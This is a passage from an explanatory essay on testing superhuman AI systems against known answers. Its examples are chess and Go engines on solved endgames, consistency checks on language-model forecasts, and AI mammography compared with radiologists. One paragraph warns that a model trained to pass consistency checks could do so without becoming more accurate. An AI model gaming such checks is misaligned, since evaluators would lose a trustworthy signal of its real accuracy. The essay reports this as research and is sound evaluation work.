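The weak network with 1,600 simulations made about as many mistakes as the strong network with no search. Together, training and search reduced the error rate from 10% to about 0.001%. With three pieces on the board, the strong network needed only 400 simulations to make no mistakes.

Haque also tested the strong network on a random 1% sample of positions from one five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. The table gives the average error rates.

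| Simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

In the five-piece ending, drawn positions were harder for Leela than won ones. With 1,600 simulations, it turned about one draw in 950 into a loss and one win in 9,000 into a draw or a loss.

### Where Leela's errors come from

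The strong network on its own made more mistakes in rare kinds of position. Haque sorted positions by how many moves the right or wrong choice would take to lead to checkmate, and the network's error rate was highest at the lengths with the fewest examples, even when the mate was near. This is probably because such positions also come up rarely in training, though Haque did not count how often they do. KataGo's neglect of large rings probably has a similar cause.

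A small search corrected nearly all the mistakes that the opponent could punish within a few moves. The remaining mistakes took longer to punish, but a long path to mate did not by itself make a position hard. Leela chose a winning move, with or without search, in the longest win in the five-piece ending, where mate is 131 single moves away.

In one of the surviving mistakes, White has a king and a pawn against a king and a pawn, and wins by pushing the pawn two squares. Both pawns then advance and become queens, but White's pawn gets there first, and the new queen gives a series of checks that force Black's king into line with its own queen, which White captures. The network picks the winning move without search. With up to 1,600 simulations, Leela instead chooses a king move that only draws, because its estimates for the early stages of the pawn race are too low. The search begins to find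 the win at about 2,200 simulations and settles on it at 2,700.

A good club player could probably calculate this race to the end, since most of the moves are forced. A player who did so and objected to Leela's king move would have been right, even though Leela would have chosen the same move with far more search.

In another position, from the five-piece sample, Leela chose a winning move for its first 36 simulations, then moves that only draw until about 80,000, and then a winning move again. Every error that Haque followed in this way disappeared with enough search. But a longer search is not always a reliable check on a shorter one, because additional search can replace a winning move with a drawing one before it finds a winning move again.

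### Stockfish

Stockfish, the other leading free chess program, uses a much smaller and faster network than Leela's. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, compared the two on endings with three to five pieces, mostly without search. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made mistakes in 1.32% and 1.07%. Stockfish did better with three pieces and in most of the five-piece tests, and Leela did better in most of the four-piece tests.

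This is a poor guide to how the programs compare in real games. Sadmine and colleagues set both to a rating of 2850, which they say was the highest available for Stockfish. That is about the level of the best human players and far below Stockfish's full strength, so the setting probably handicapped it. Stockfish's small network, designed for speed, also needs search more than Leela's large one does. When both programs could search up to 400 positions on four difficult tests, both improved a lot and the gap narrowed, though Leela stayed ahead.

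They also looked at positions in which White is winning and attacks Black's last pawn, which a human would usually just take. With king, queen and rook against king and pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions where Stockfish went wrong, compared with 57.5% of those where it went right. This suggests a specific weakness, but the figures don't show how often taking the pawn was the winning move.

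Sadmine and colleagues measured how bad the mistakes were by average centipawn loss, which many chess websites also use to grade players. It takes a program's score for the best move, subtracts its score for the move played, and expresses the difference in hundredths of a pawn. If the program's evaluation of the position is wrong, the loss will be wrong too, so the measure still relies on an expert's judgment, in this case the program's. Checking whether a move changes the result under perfect play avoids this problem.

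### Go endgames that split into separate parts

Go cannot have databases like these because players add stones instead of removing them, so the number of possible positions does not shrink towards the end. Programs can solve the game on very small boards, such as five by five. On the full board they can solve only certain endgames, where walls of safe stones separate the remaining open areas, so a move in one area affects the others only by using up a turn.

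Analyzing each remaining area of a Go board separately saves a great deal of work. Suppose five areas remain, each lasts four moves, and each player has only one sensible move there at any time. Since either player may make each move, an area has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible positions. A program that treats the areas separately has to examine 155 positions, while one that treats the board as a whole has to examine up to 31⁵ combinations, or about 28.6 million.

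Martin Müller's solver finds the safe stones and the separate areas in a Go endgame, and calculates the value of each area using combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that consist of independent parts. Then it compares how much each available move would gain. If one move gains at least as much as every other in all circumstances, it is the best move, and the solver needs no further search. Sometimes neither of two moves is better in all circumstances, because one takes points now and the other leaves a threat for later. The solver then searches the competing moves to the end of the game. It can solve endgames with more than 60 moves to go.

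Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, tested KataGo on 22 endgames from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so giving up any points loses the game. The endgames are therefore a strict test for KataGo, which often gives up points when it is comfortably ahead.

They added a version of the same problems with clearer walls so that the solver could handle them. They also used the solver to produce two larger sets, one by playing out nine of the problems perfectly and the other from parts of a single problem. The table shows how often KataGo chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

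| Test set | Positions | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Problems with clearer walls | 22 | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect continuations | 126 | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one problem | 371 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The larger sets are much easier because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have one or two. Each of the 22 problems is worth 4.5 percentage points, so the 73.6% is a rough figure, but KataGo clearly fails a good share of them.

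Husna and Müller also had KataGo play the endgames out against the solver. KataGo played White in positions that White should win, and kept the win in 90.8% of the games that began from perfect continuations. The solver won every time when it played White in the same positions. Müller's talk on the same work (Haque, Husna and colleagues, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*) gives the score as 109 wins and 11 losses. KataGo used 500 visits per move according to the paper and 100 according to the talk. A program that is right 98% of the time can easily lose one game in ten, because it has to find several correct moves in a row.

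In the perfect continuations, KataGo chose a winning move 97.6% of the time but the move that gains the most only 85% of the time, counting the positions where one move gains more than any other. This fits the explanation for AlphaGo's slack moves.

### A move that KataGo never found

In one of the original problems, only one move wins. Before any search, KataGo's network gives that move a probability of about 10%, and three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Husna and Müller let the search run past 200,000 visits, but it never chose the winning move. After 25,600 visits it focused almost entirely on one of the losing moves. KataGo put White's chance of winning below 40% whatever White played, although White wins with perfect play.

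In another problem, a longer search made KataGo's choice worse. White had four winning moves, and after about 1,600 visits KataGo chose one of them. With a deeper search, its estimate for that move fell and it switched to a losing move. This time it gave high estimates to both winning and losing moves and could not tell them apart, so its correct choice at 1,600 visits was mostly luck.

Husna and Müller tested the strong network with up to 102,400 visits, but its success rate on the hard problems rose at first with more search and then fell. They found that KataGo struggles with long corridors, narrow strips of empty points that one player can enter and the other can close. Several corridors may differ in value by only a fraction of a point, and the network has not learned the differences. It often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less.

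Berlekamp and Wolfe would lose to KataGo at ordinary Go, but they could correctly say it was wrong on these problems because their method does not require them to be the stronger player. The method also makes clear which assumption to question, which is that the areas are separate.

### Awari programs and the limits of a good record

Awari, an African board game in which players move and capture seeds, is small enough for a computer to solve completely. Science News reported that John Romein and Henri Bal, of the Free University in Amsterdam, had calculated the best move in all 889,063,398,406 positions that can occur. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

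Romein and Bal then checked the moves of two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. According to Husna and Müller, Marvin chose a correct move only 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, though people had assumed that both were almost perfect. Nobody had noticed the mistakes, because no player was good enough to punish them consistently.

The Awari figures come from real tournament games, unlike the chess and Go ones. But the programs are more than 25 years old, and modern ones may be more accurate. Solving more games would allow more such tests. *Othello is solved* (Takizawa, 2023) announces a computer proof that Othello, with about 10²⁸ possible positions, is also a draw.

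### What the solved positions leave out

Leela's error rate of 0.028% and KataGo's of 26% don't measure how often these superhuman programs err in ordinary games. Haque's positions are random arrangements of a few pieces, many of which would never occur between good players. Berlekamp and Wolfe designed their problems to be difficult. Chess positions with 20 pieces and Go positions with no safe walls may be harder or easier for the programs than these test positions.

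Extrapolating from small endings to larger ones is risky. In Haque's tests with 1,600 simulations, Leela's error rate was more than 60 times as high with five pieces as with four, but part of the increase comes from the choice of ending. Haque tested only one five-piece ending and picked it because it contains difficult positions. Sadmine and colleagues, who used no search and a different selection of endings, found a much smaller rise. Leela's error rate in won positions was between 0.2% and 1.8% with four pieces and between 1.0% and 3.4% with five.

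The figures still show that an expert's objection is much more likely to be right in some tasks than in others. The expert in the earlier example objects to 80% of real errors and 5% of good decisions. If Leela errs in 0.028% of positions, only about 0.4% of this expert's objections are right. If KataGo errs in 26% of positions, about 85% are. The expert's two rates are invented, but researchers could measure real ones by showing grandmasters Leela's moves in solved positions from the database and counting how often they object to the good moves and to the bad ones. None of these studies did so.

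Defining a mistake as a change of result also has drawbacks, including that it ignores progress toward a win. A player with a king and rook against a lone king can keep moving the rook back and forth between safe squares. The player still has a winning position after each move, so no move is a mistake, but the game ends in a draw. Haque and colleagues did not study how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule in this way, leaving that for later work.

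A second drawback is that the definition ignores how hard a position is for a fallible opponent. Under it, two moves that both keep a draw are equally good, even when a typical opponent goes wrong 40% of the time after one and 1% of the time after the other.

The definition gives no guidance in a lost position, such as Lee Sedol's before the wedge if KataGo is right, and the researchers left these positions out of their tests. A measure that covered them would need a model of the opponent and would be only as good as that model. Stiller mentions Peter Jansen's work in the early 1990s on how to play endgames against opponents who make mistakes.

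Most positions in chess and Go are out of reach of any database or solver, but it is still possible to prove that a program makes mistakes in them. Perfect play from the same starting position always has the same result, but Haque and colleagues point out that the best programs' games against themselves end in different ways. If a program playing itself wins some games as White and some as Black, at least some of those games contain a mistake, though the results don't show which move was wrong.

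## Testing a superhuman system for contradictions

Conflicting game results or conflicting answers can prove that a program made a mistake somewhere. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds a general method on this reasoning. A tester asks a system several related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right.

In their example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It is hard to say whether 50% is a good estimate. But a team must get through the group stage to win the tournament, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

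Each rule has a part *P* about the questions and a part *Q* about the answers. Here *P* is the fact that Argentina cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, and *Q* is the requirement that the chance of surviving be at least as high as the chance of winning. People have to be sure that whenever *P* holds for the questions, *Q* holds for the true answers. A system *f* is consistent with the rule if, for all questions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on,

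$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

The true answers satisfy *Q*, so if the system's answers don't, at least one of them is wrong, though the contradiction alone doesn't show which. The size of the contradiction sets a minimum for the error. If the system gives a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one answer must be off by at least five percentage points. If both were closer than that, the true chance of winning would be above 45% and the true chance of surviving the group stage would be below it, which is impossible because winning requires surviving the group stage.

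A contradiction almost always shows a real error, however strong the system is, whereas an expert's opinion of a single decision becomes less reliable as the system gets stronger. The tester can find a contradiction without having an opinion about the subject. However, the method misses the many errors that don't contradict anything the tester thought to ask about.

### Leela's contradictions

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero with 400 visits per position, enough for superhuman play. Leela rates each position on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), with 0 for a draw.

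They checked Leela's evaluations in four ways. When a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the result of best play, so the evaluations before and after should agree. They should also roughly agree when the player makes the move Leela recommends, although a small change is legitimate because less of the game remains uncertain. Swapping the two players' positions and whose turn it is should make no difference either. On a board with no pawns and no castling, the rules are the same in every direction, so rotating or reflecting the board should leave the evaluation unchanged.

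The first three checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so to test rotations and reflections the researchers generated 200,000 random ones, giving each side the same four pieces. These positions have eight pieces, just too many for the complete endgame databases to cover. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

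| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0 |

A difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Contradictions of that size were rare, with about 120 among the 400,000 recommended moves. Swapping the colours hardly ever caused one, perhaps because Leela always evaluates a position from the perspective of the player to move.

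In published examples, rotating or mirroring a chess position changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. A novice who knows only how the pieces move can see that the two versions are equivalent, so Leela has misjudged at least one of them.

A wrong evaluation doesn't always lead to a wrong move, because Leela might choose the best move in both versions. But in a position from a master game, the contradiction did affect the move. Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move it put them at 0%, because White could now give mate. People can tell that the 68% evaluation was wrong because they can check the mate.

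More search reduced contradictions, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues raised the number of visits eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, the share of positions with differences above 0.05 after recommended moves fell by a factor of 3, from 19.5% to 6.5%. The share with differences above 0.25 fell by a factor of about 6.6. At these rates, halving the contradictions takes two to four times as much search.

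The researchers also searched deliberately for contradictions. Their program started from 1,000 random pawnless positions, kept those whose evaluation changed most when the board was turned upside down, and combined and slightly altered them for up to 20 generations. With 1,600 visits, it found differences above 0.75 in about 45 of the 50,000 positions it examined (0.09%), compared with about five (0.01%) for random sampling. A second run found them in 0.2% of positions. Random sampling found more of the small differences.

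Stockfish also contradicted itself on all four checks, but its figures are not comparable with Leela's because it reports a certain win much more readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes two other studies of Stockfish. One tested similar rules on more than 40,000 positions and found noticeable deviations for every rule. The other reproduced this result with the same shallow search, but found Stockfish much more consistent with deeper searches, different versions and positions from real games. A contradiction rate therefore depends on the program, how much it searches and the kind of position tested.

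### Forecasts and bail decisions by the models of 2023

Few systems outside games were superhuman in 2023, so Fluri and colleagues turned to tasks where the truth is hard to establish for other reasons. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events years ahead. The chances of an event and of its opposite should add up to 100%, and rewording a question should not change the answer. Predictions of the men's 100-metre record should not get slower over time. The last check was Bayes' rule,

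$$\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$$

in which both sides are the chance that *A* and *B* both happen. For example, *A* could be a Republican victory in a presidential election and *B* the party winning the popular vote. The table shows how often the models broke each rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
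| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness explains little of this. When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, differences between the answers accounted for less than 20% of the bad violations in the rewording test. GPT-3.5-turbo often mishandled the word "not". Prompting GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and then answer both cut its rate of bad violations on opposite questions from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

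To test bail decisions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects, then made some records worse and others better. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. Contradictions were rarer than in forecasting, probably because each case had only a few facts, to which a model can apply a simple rule.

A smaller model, trained to predict whether a court would find a human rights violation, was very consistent when researchers reworded a random fact of the case. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its predictions of no violation but only 7% of its predictions of a violation. As with Leela, random sampling can therefore miss a weakness that a targeted search finds easily.

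The simplest rule is that the same question should get the same answer. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 difficult questions to three leading models 20 times each, with identical wording and the setting meant to minimise randomness. Each question asked which of two parties should win. Claude 3.5 gave both answers on 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Lawyers can see that some of these answers are wrong even if they disagree about who should win.

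### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

All these models are now obsolete, but the method is more useful if a system's contradictions also indicate how accurate it is. Forecasting is a good way to test this, because the outcomes eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared models' contradictions with their accuracy on questions that had already resolved.

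They measured inconsistency by the money a gambler could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election and will trade at those odds. A gambler sells it a ticket on each party, each worth $1 if that party wins, for 60 cents apiece. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the profit is at least 20 cents whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues assumed a market whose prices move as people trade. If the forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is then

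$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Answers of 50% and 60% add up to 110% instead of 100% and give a profit of 0.010, the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points off, but they give a profit of 0.057 because a few points change the odds much more near certainty. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed between 18% and 66% of cases, depending on the check and the set of questions.

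They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Models that contradicted themselves more tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation between 0.49 and 0.85 for all ten checks combined. The highest correlation for a single check was 0.92, on questions from forecasting websites. That check tests whether the chance of *A* times the chance of *B* given *A* equals the chance of both. The check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on the same questions but −0.36 on questions generated from news articles, where models that contradicted themselves more tended to forecast slightly better.

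Some of the correlation arises because models that are good at one task are usually good at others. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets of questions. There were also few models, and the researchers left out those that did worse than always answering 50%.

Results from 2025 were mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two simple checks, one of which tested that they did not rate bitcoin likelier to pass $220,000 than $200,000. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) repeated Paleka's checks on a small model before and after training it on forecasting. Violations fell by 67% when one event implied another and by 75% when a question combined two events, but rose by 46% for an event and its opposite. Improving some kinds of consistency evidently doesn't improve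 the others, as Fluri and colleagues had found with their instructions to GPT-4.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the next day's stock returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 events, each a single range or a combination of ranges. One model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, which is 3.3 points more than their sum. The discrepancy involves three forecasts, so at least one must be off by 1.1 points or more. Andrews and Sarkar prove that, in their version of the measure, the profit a gambler can guarantee by betting against the forecasts equals this minimum error.

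The average minimum error ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the newer models may have seen the outcomes during training, which would inflate their measured accuracy.

The contradictions depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked their questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, contradictions increased when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and increased most when the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling of "around 70%". They nearly disappeared when all 14 questions came in one request. A tester who wants to find contradictions should ask each question in a separate request, so that the system can't adjust its answers to fit one another.

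### Contradictions as a warning about single answers

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, examined seven models using invented cases with known answers. In one, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model has to judge from past reports which kind each one is. The correct answers are that one newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful, and that the plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if it is and 37.4% if it isn't. The overall chance must then be

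$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate request. He then compared the model's direct answer for the plant with the probability its other answers implied. He measured the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The table also gives the direct answer's average error, also in log-odds, for small and large gaps.

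| Model | Average gap | Error when gap is at most 0.1 | Error when gap is over 0.5 (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) |

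The models' answers almost always followed simple rules, such as that the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 100%. The contradictions appeared when a model had to infer something it had not been told, such as whether a source is careful. For the two most consistent models, probabilities that should have agreed differed by no more than about two percentage points on average. These models also wrote the least reasoning, about 400 to 500 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, compared with 16,900 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

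Within every model, a large gap between the direct answer and the implied one was a sign of an inaccurate answer. Potash points out that logic guarantees part of this, because when the two answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A user can measure the gap without knowing the right answer, so the warning works even for questions nobody can check. Which answer was more trustworthy varied by model. When the two answers disagreed strongly, the implied one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku.

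### Removing the contradictions

Changing contradictory answers so that they agree can make one of them less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) considers a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it less accurate.

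Even then, the change reduces the two forecasts' total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025. The total always falls for rules about sums and orderings, because the truth is consistent, and moving to the nearest consistent answers cannot take a set of answers further from the truth overall. But the reduction may be small, and the answer somebody needed may get worse.

Yuan and colleagues tested several remedies for contradictions on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. The sum of the probabilities it gave an event and its opposite differed from 100% by a root mean square of about 22 percentage points. The table shows how each remedy changed the Brier score, where a negative change is an improvement.

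| Remedy | Change in Brier score | Contradictions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the answers agree | −2.8% | all |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its answers | +4.0% | all |
| Averaging ten forecasts of each question | −6.6% | 42–53% |
| A second model trained to revise the forecasts | −9.3% | 83–86% |
| The same, without training for consistency | −9.7% | 37–52% |
| The same as the fourth, without seeing GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | 79–82% |

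The second model read the forecasts and reasons for a whole group of related questions, and its training rewarded both accuracy and agreement. This improved both, as Yuan and colleagues say. But accuracy was at least as good without the reward for agreement, so the gain in accuracy seems to have come from learning from past outcomes and from reading GPT-5.1's reasons. Paleka and colleagues had a similar result when they corrected a weaker model's forecasts by betting its answers against each other. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably more accurate.

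Consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, but a developer can make a forecaster consistent without making it much more accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that training a model to pass the consistency checks could have this result, and the model's score on the checks would then be a poor guide to its accuracy.

### Passing the checks and being wrong

A system can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who answers 50% to every question never contradicts themselves about an event and its opposite, or about two wordings of the same question. Andrews and Sarkar describe a more extreme case, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster passes every consistency check, but its predictions are wrong every day. An AI that grades other systems can also consistently prefer bad answers.

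KataGo's weakness with rings shows how much the choice of rule matters. Rotating a Go board doesn't change the game, so KataGo's estimate should stay the same. But KataGo would probably overlook a threatened ring from every angle, so this check would find nothing. A tester could expose the weakness with another rule, that a position cannot be worth more to a player than it is after the opponent's best reply. KataGo violates this rule when a single move makes its estimate collapse, but the tester would first have to put such a ring on the board.

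The rule also has to be true. One set of reworded questions from Fluri and colleagues includes a question about whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths and another about whether it will cause at least 100 casualties. Casualties normally include the wounded, so a forecaster is right to give the second question a higher probability, but the check counts this as a contradiction. Even the rule that a sprint record never gets slower has an exception, because officials annulled Ben Johnson's 100-metre record after he admitted doping. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand but acknowledge that some faulty ones may remain.

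In chess, the rules people are sure of concern symmetry and forced moves. They don't cover whether to close the centre or give up a pawn for an attack, the decisions where an expert is most likely to misjudge a stronger player. Two positions that differ by one pawn may have quite different best moves, and nobody can say in advance how their evaluations should be related.

Forecasts that influence events are also hard to test for contradictions. Suppose a trusted system gives a bank a 30% chance of failing. Customers who read this may withdraw their money, raising the chance to 60%. Two copies of the system could then give different answers and both be right, if one forecast assumes secrecy and the other assumes publication. The method assumes that related questions share one fixed set of true answers, and Fluri and colleagues say it doesn't handle such cases in its current form.

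Most forecasts, though, can eventually be checked against what happened. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, so anyone can record a model's contradictions now and compare them with its accuracy once the questions resolve.

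## Breast-cancer screening: who is right when the AI and the radiologists disagree

Reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is like making a forecast, because nobody can be certain from the image whether the woman has cancer, and it may take years to find out. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, which may include a biopsy, a tissue sample that a pathologist examines for cancer.

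Commercial AI programs now read the same images as radiologists and score each one for cancer risk. They often disagree with radiologists, and it is unsettled whether they are better than the best radiologists.

### When radiologists write the answer key

The quickest way to grade an AI that reads mammograms is to compare its answers with those of radiologists, but this counts any cancer that only the AI finds as a false alarm. Suppose 80 women out of 10,000 have cancer. Radiologists find 56 of the cancers, and the AI finds 68, including 50 of the radiologists' 56. Graded against the radiologists' readings, the AI has missed six cancers and raised 18 false alarms, although it found 85% of the cancers and they found 70%. Only an AI that copied the radiologists' readings, including their misses, could get a perfect score.

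These figures are invented, but 70% is realistic. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70–72% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. Radiologists also disagree with one another. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, 23% of the cancers found at screening had been scored negative by one of the two radiologists. Grading a program against that radiologist alone would count correct detections of those cancers as errors.

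Biopsies are a better way to check who is right, because the pathologist examines the tissue. But only recalled women have them, and radiologists decide whom to recall. If the program flags a cancer and the consensus meeting dismisses the flag, the woman has no biopsy, and the flag looks like a false alarm until the cancer is found some other way.

### What happened to the disputed examinations

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, two radiologists read the mammograms of 54,991 women without seeing the program's results. An examination went to the consensus meeting if either radiologist or the program flagged it. The first two columns of figures come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is the first two multiplied together.

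| Flagged by | Recalled | Had cancer, among those recalled | Confirmed cancers per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| The AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The meeting dismissed more than 95% of the examinations that only the AI had flagged. The few women it recalled from this group were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled on one radiologist's suspicion. They were about four times as likely to have invasive cancer, which has spread into the surrounding tissue, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

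Part of the gap arises because the meeting recalled only the most convincing cases, which raises the share with cancer. The last column allows for this, and the AI's lone flags still yielded twice as many cancers as a single radiologist's. But the column counts only cancers in recalled women, so every figure in it is a minimum. The AI's figure is probably the furthest below the true value because the meeting dismissed so many of its flags. The investigators planned to count the cancers that appeared later among the dismissed women.

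*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a much larger German study, found a similar pattern, though it did not assign examinations at random. The program warned radiologists when they were about to pass an examination that it rated as highly suspicious. They accepted 1,077 warnings, which led to 541 recalls, and 204 of those recalls (38%) found cancer. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations that the program had rated normal to consensus review. These led to 1,905 recalls, of which only 20 (1%) found cancer. A radiologist had looked again and agreed with the program before each of the 541 recalls, so the 38% does not measure the program's accuracy alone.

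### Waiting for the cancers to appear

The alternative to human labels is to wait and see which women turn out to have cancer. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next round. If the woman or her doctor finds a lump, the resulting diagnosis doesn't depend on how anyone read the mammogram.

An interval cancer doesn't prove that the radiologists made a mistake, since the tumour may have been invisible on the mammogram or grown afterwards. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see nothing abnormal in 82 cases (69%), even in hindsight.

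AI programs also miss many interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of one program on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. The program had improved at recognizing cancers that radiologists had already found, but not those they had missed.

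The largest test of early scores also comes from Norway, where doctors have had to report cancers to a national registry since 1953. Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, ran a commercial program on old mammograms from 116,495 women who had each attended three consecutive screenings, two years apart. None had been diagnosed with cancer before the third. The third screening detected cancer in 1,265 of them, and another 342 developed interval cancers within two years.

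The program scored each breast from 0 to 100. The table covers both groups of cancers. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who had or later developed cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two rows treat the highest 1% of scores as positive.

| | First screening | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the breast with the eventual cancer | 18.9 | 28.5 | 72.2 |
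| Mean score of the same woman's other breast | 9.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Share of the eventual cancers flagged | 4.5% | 8.6% | 52.9% |
| Share of flagged women with an eventual cancer | 8% | 15% | 52% |

The program therefore picked up a signal four to six years before diagnosis, and did about as well as the risk calculators doctors already use. Its 8% compares with 1.4% for all the women in the study. But the early signal was weaker than the averages suggest. At the first screening, half of the breasts that later developed cancer scored 4 or less.

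Human judgement still affects this answer key. At the third screening, the AUC was 0.97 for cancers that radiologists had detected and 0.78 for interval cancers. The first figure overstates the program's ability because it covers only cancers that people could see. Gjesvik and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure how well the program would do alone.

### High scores without a visible tumour

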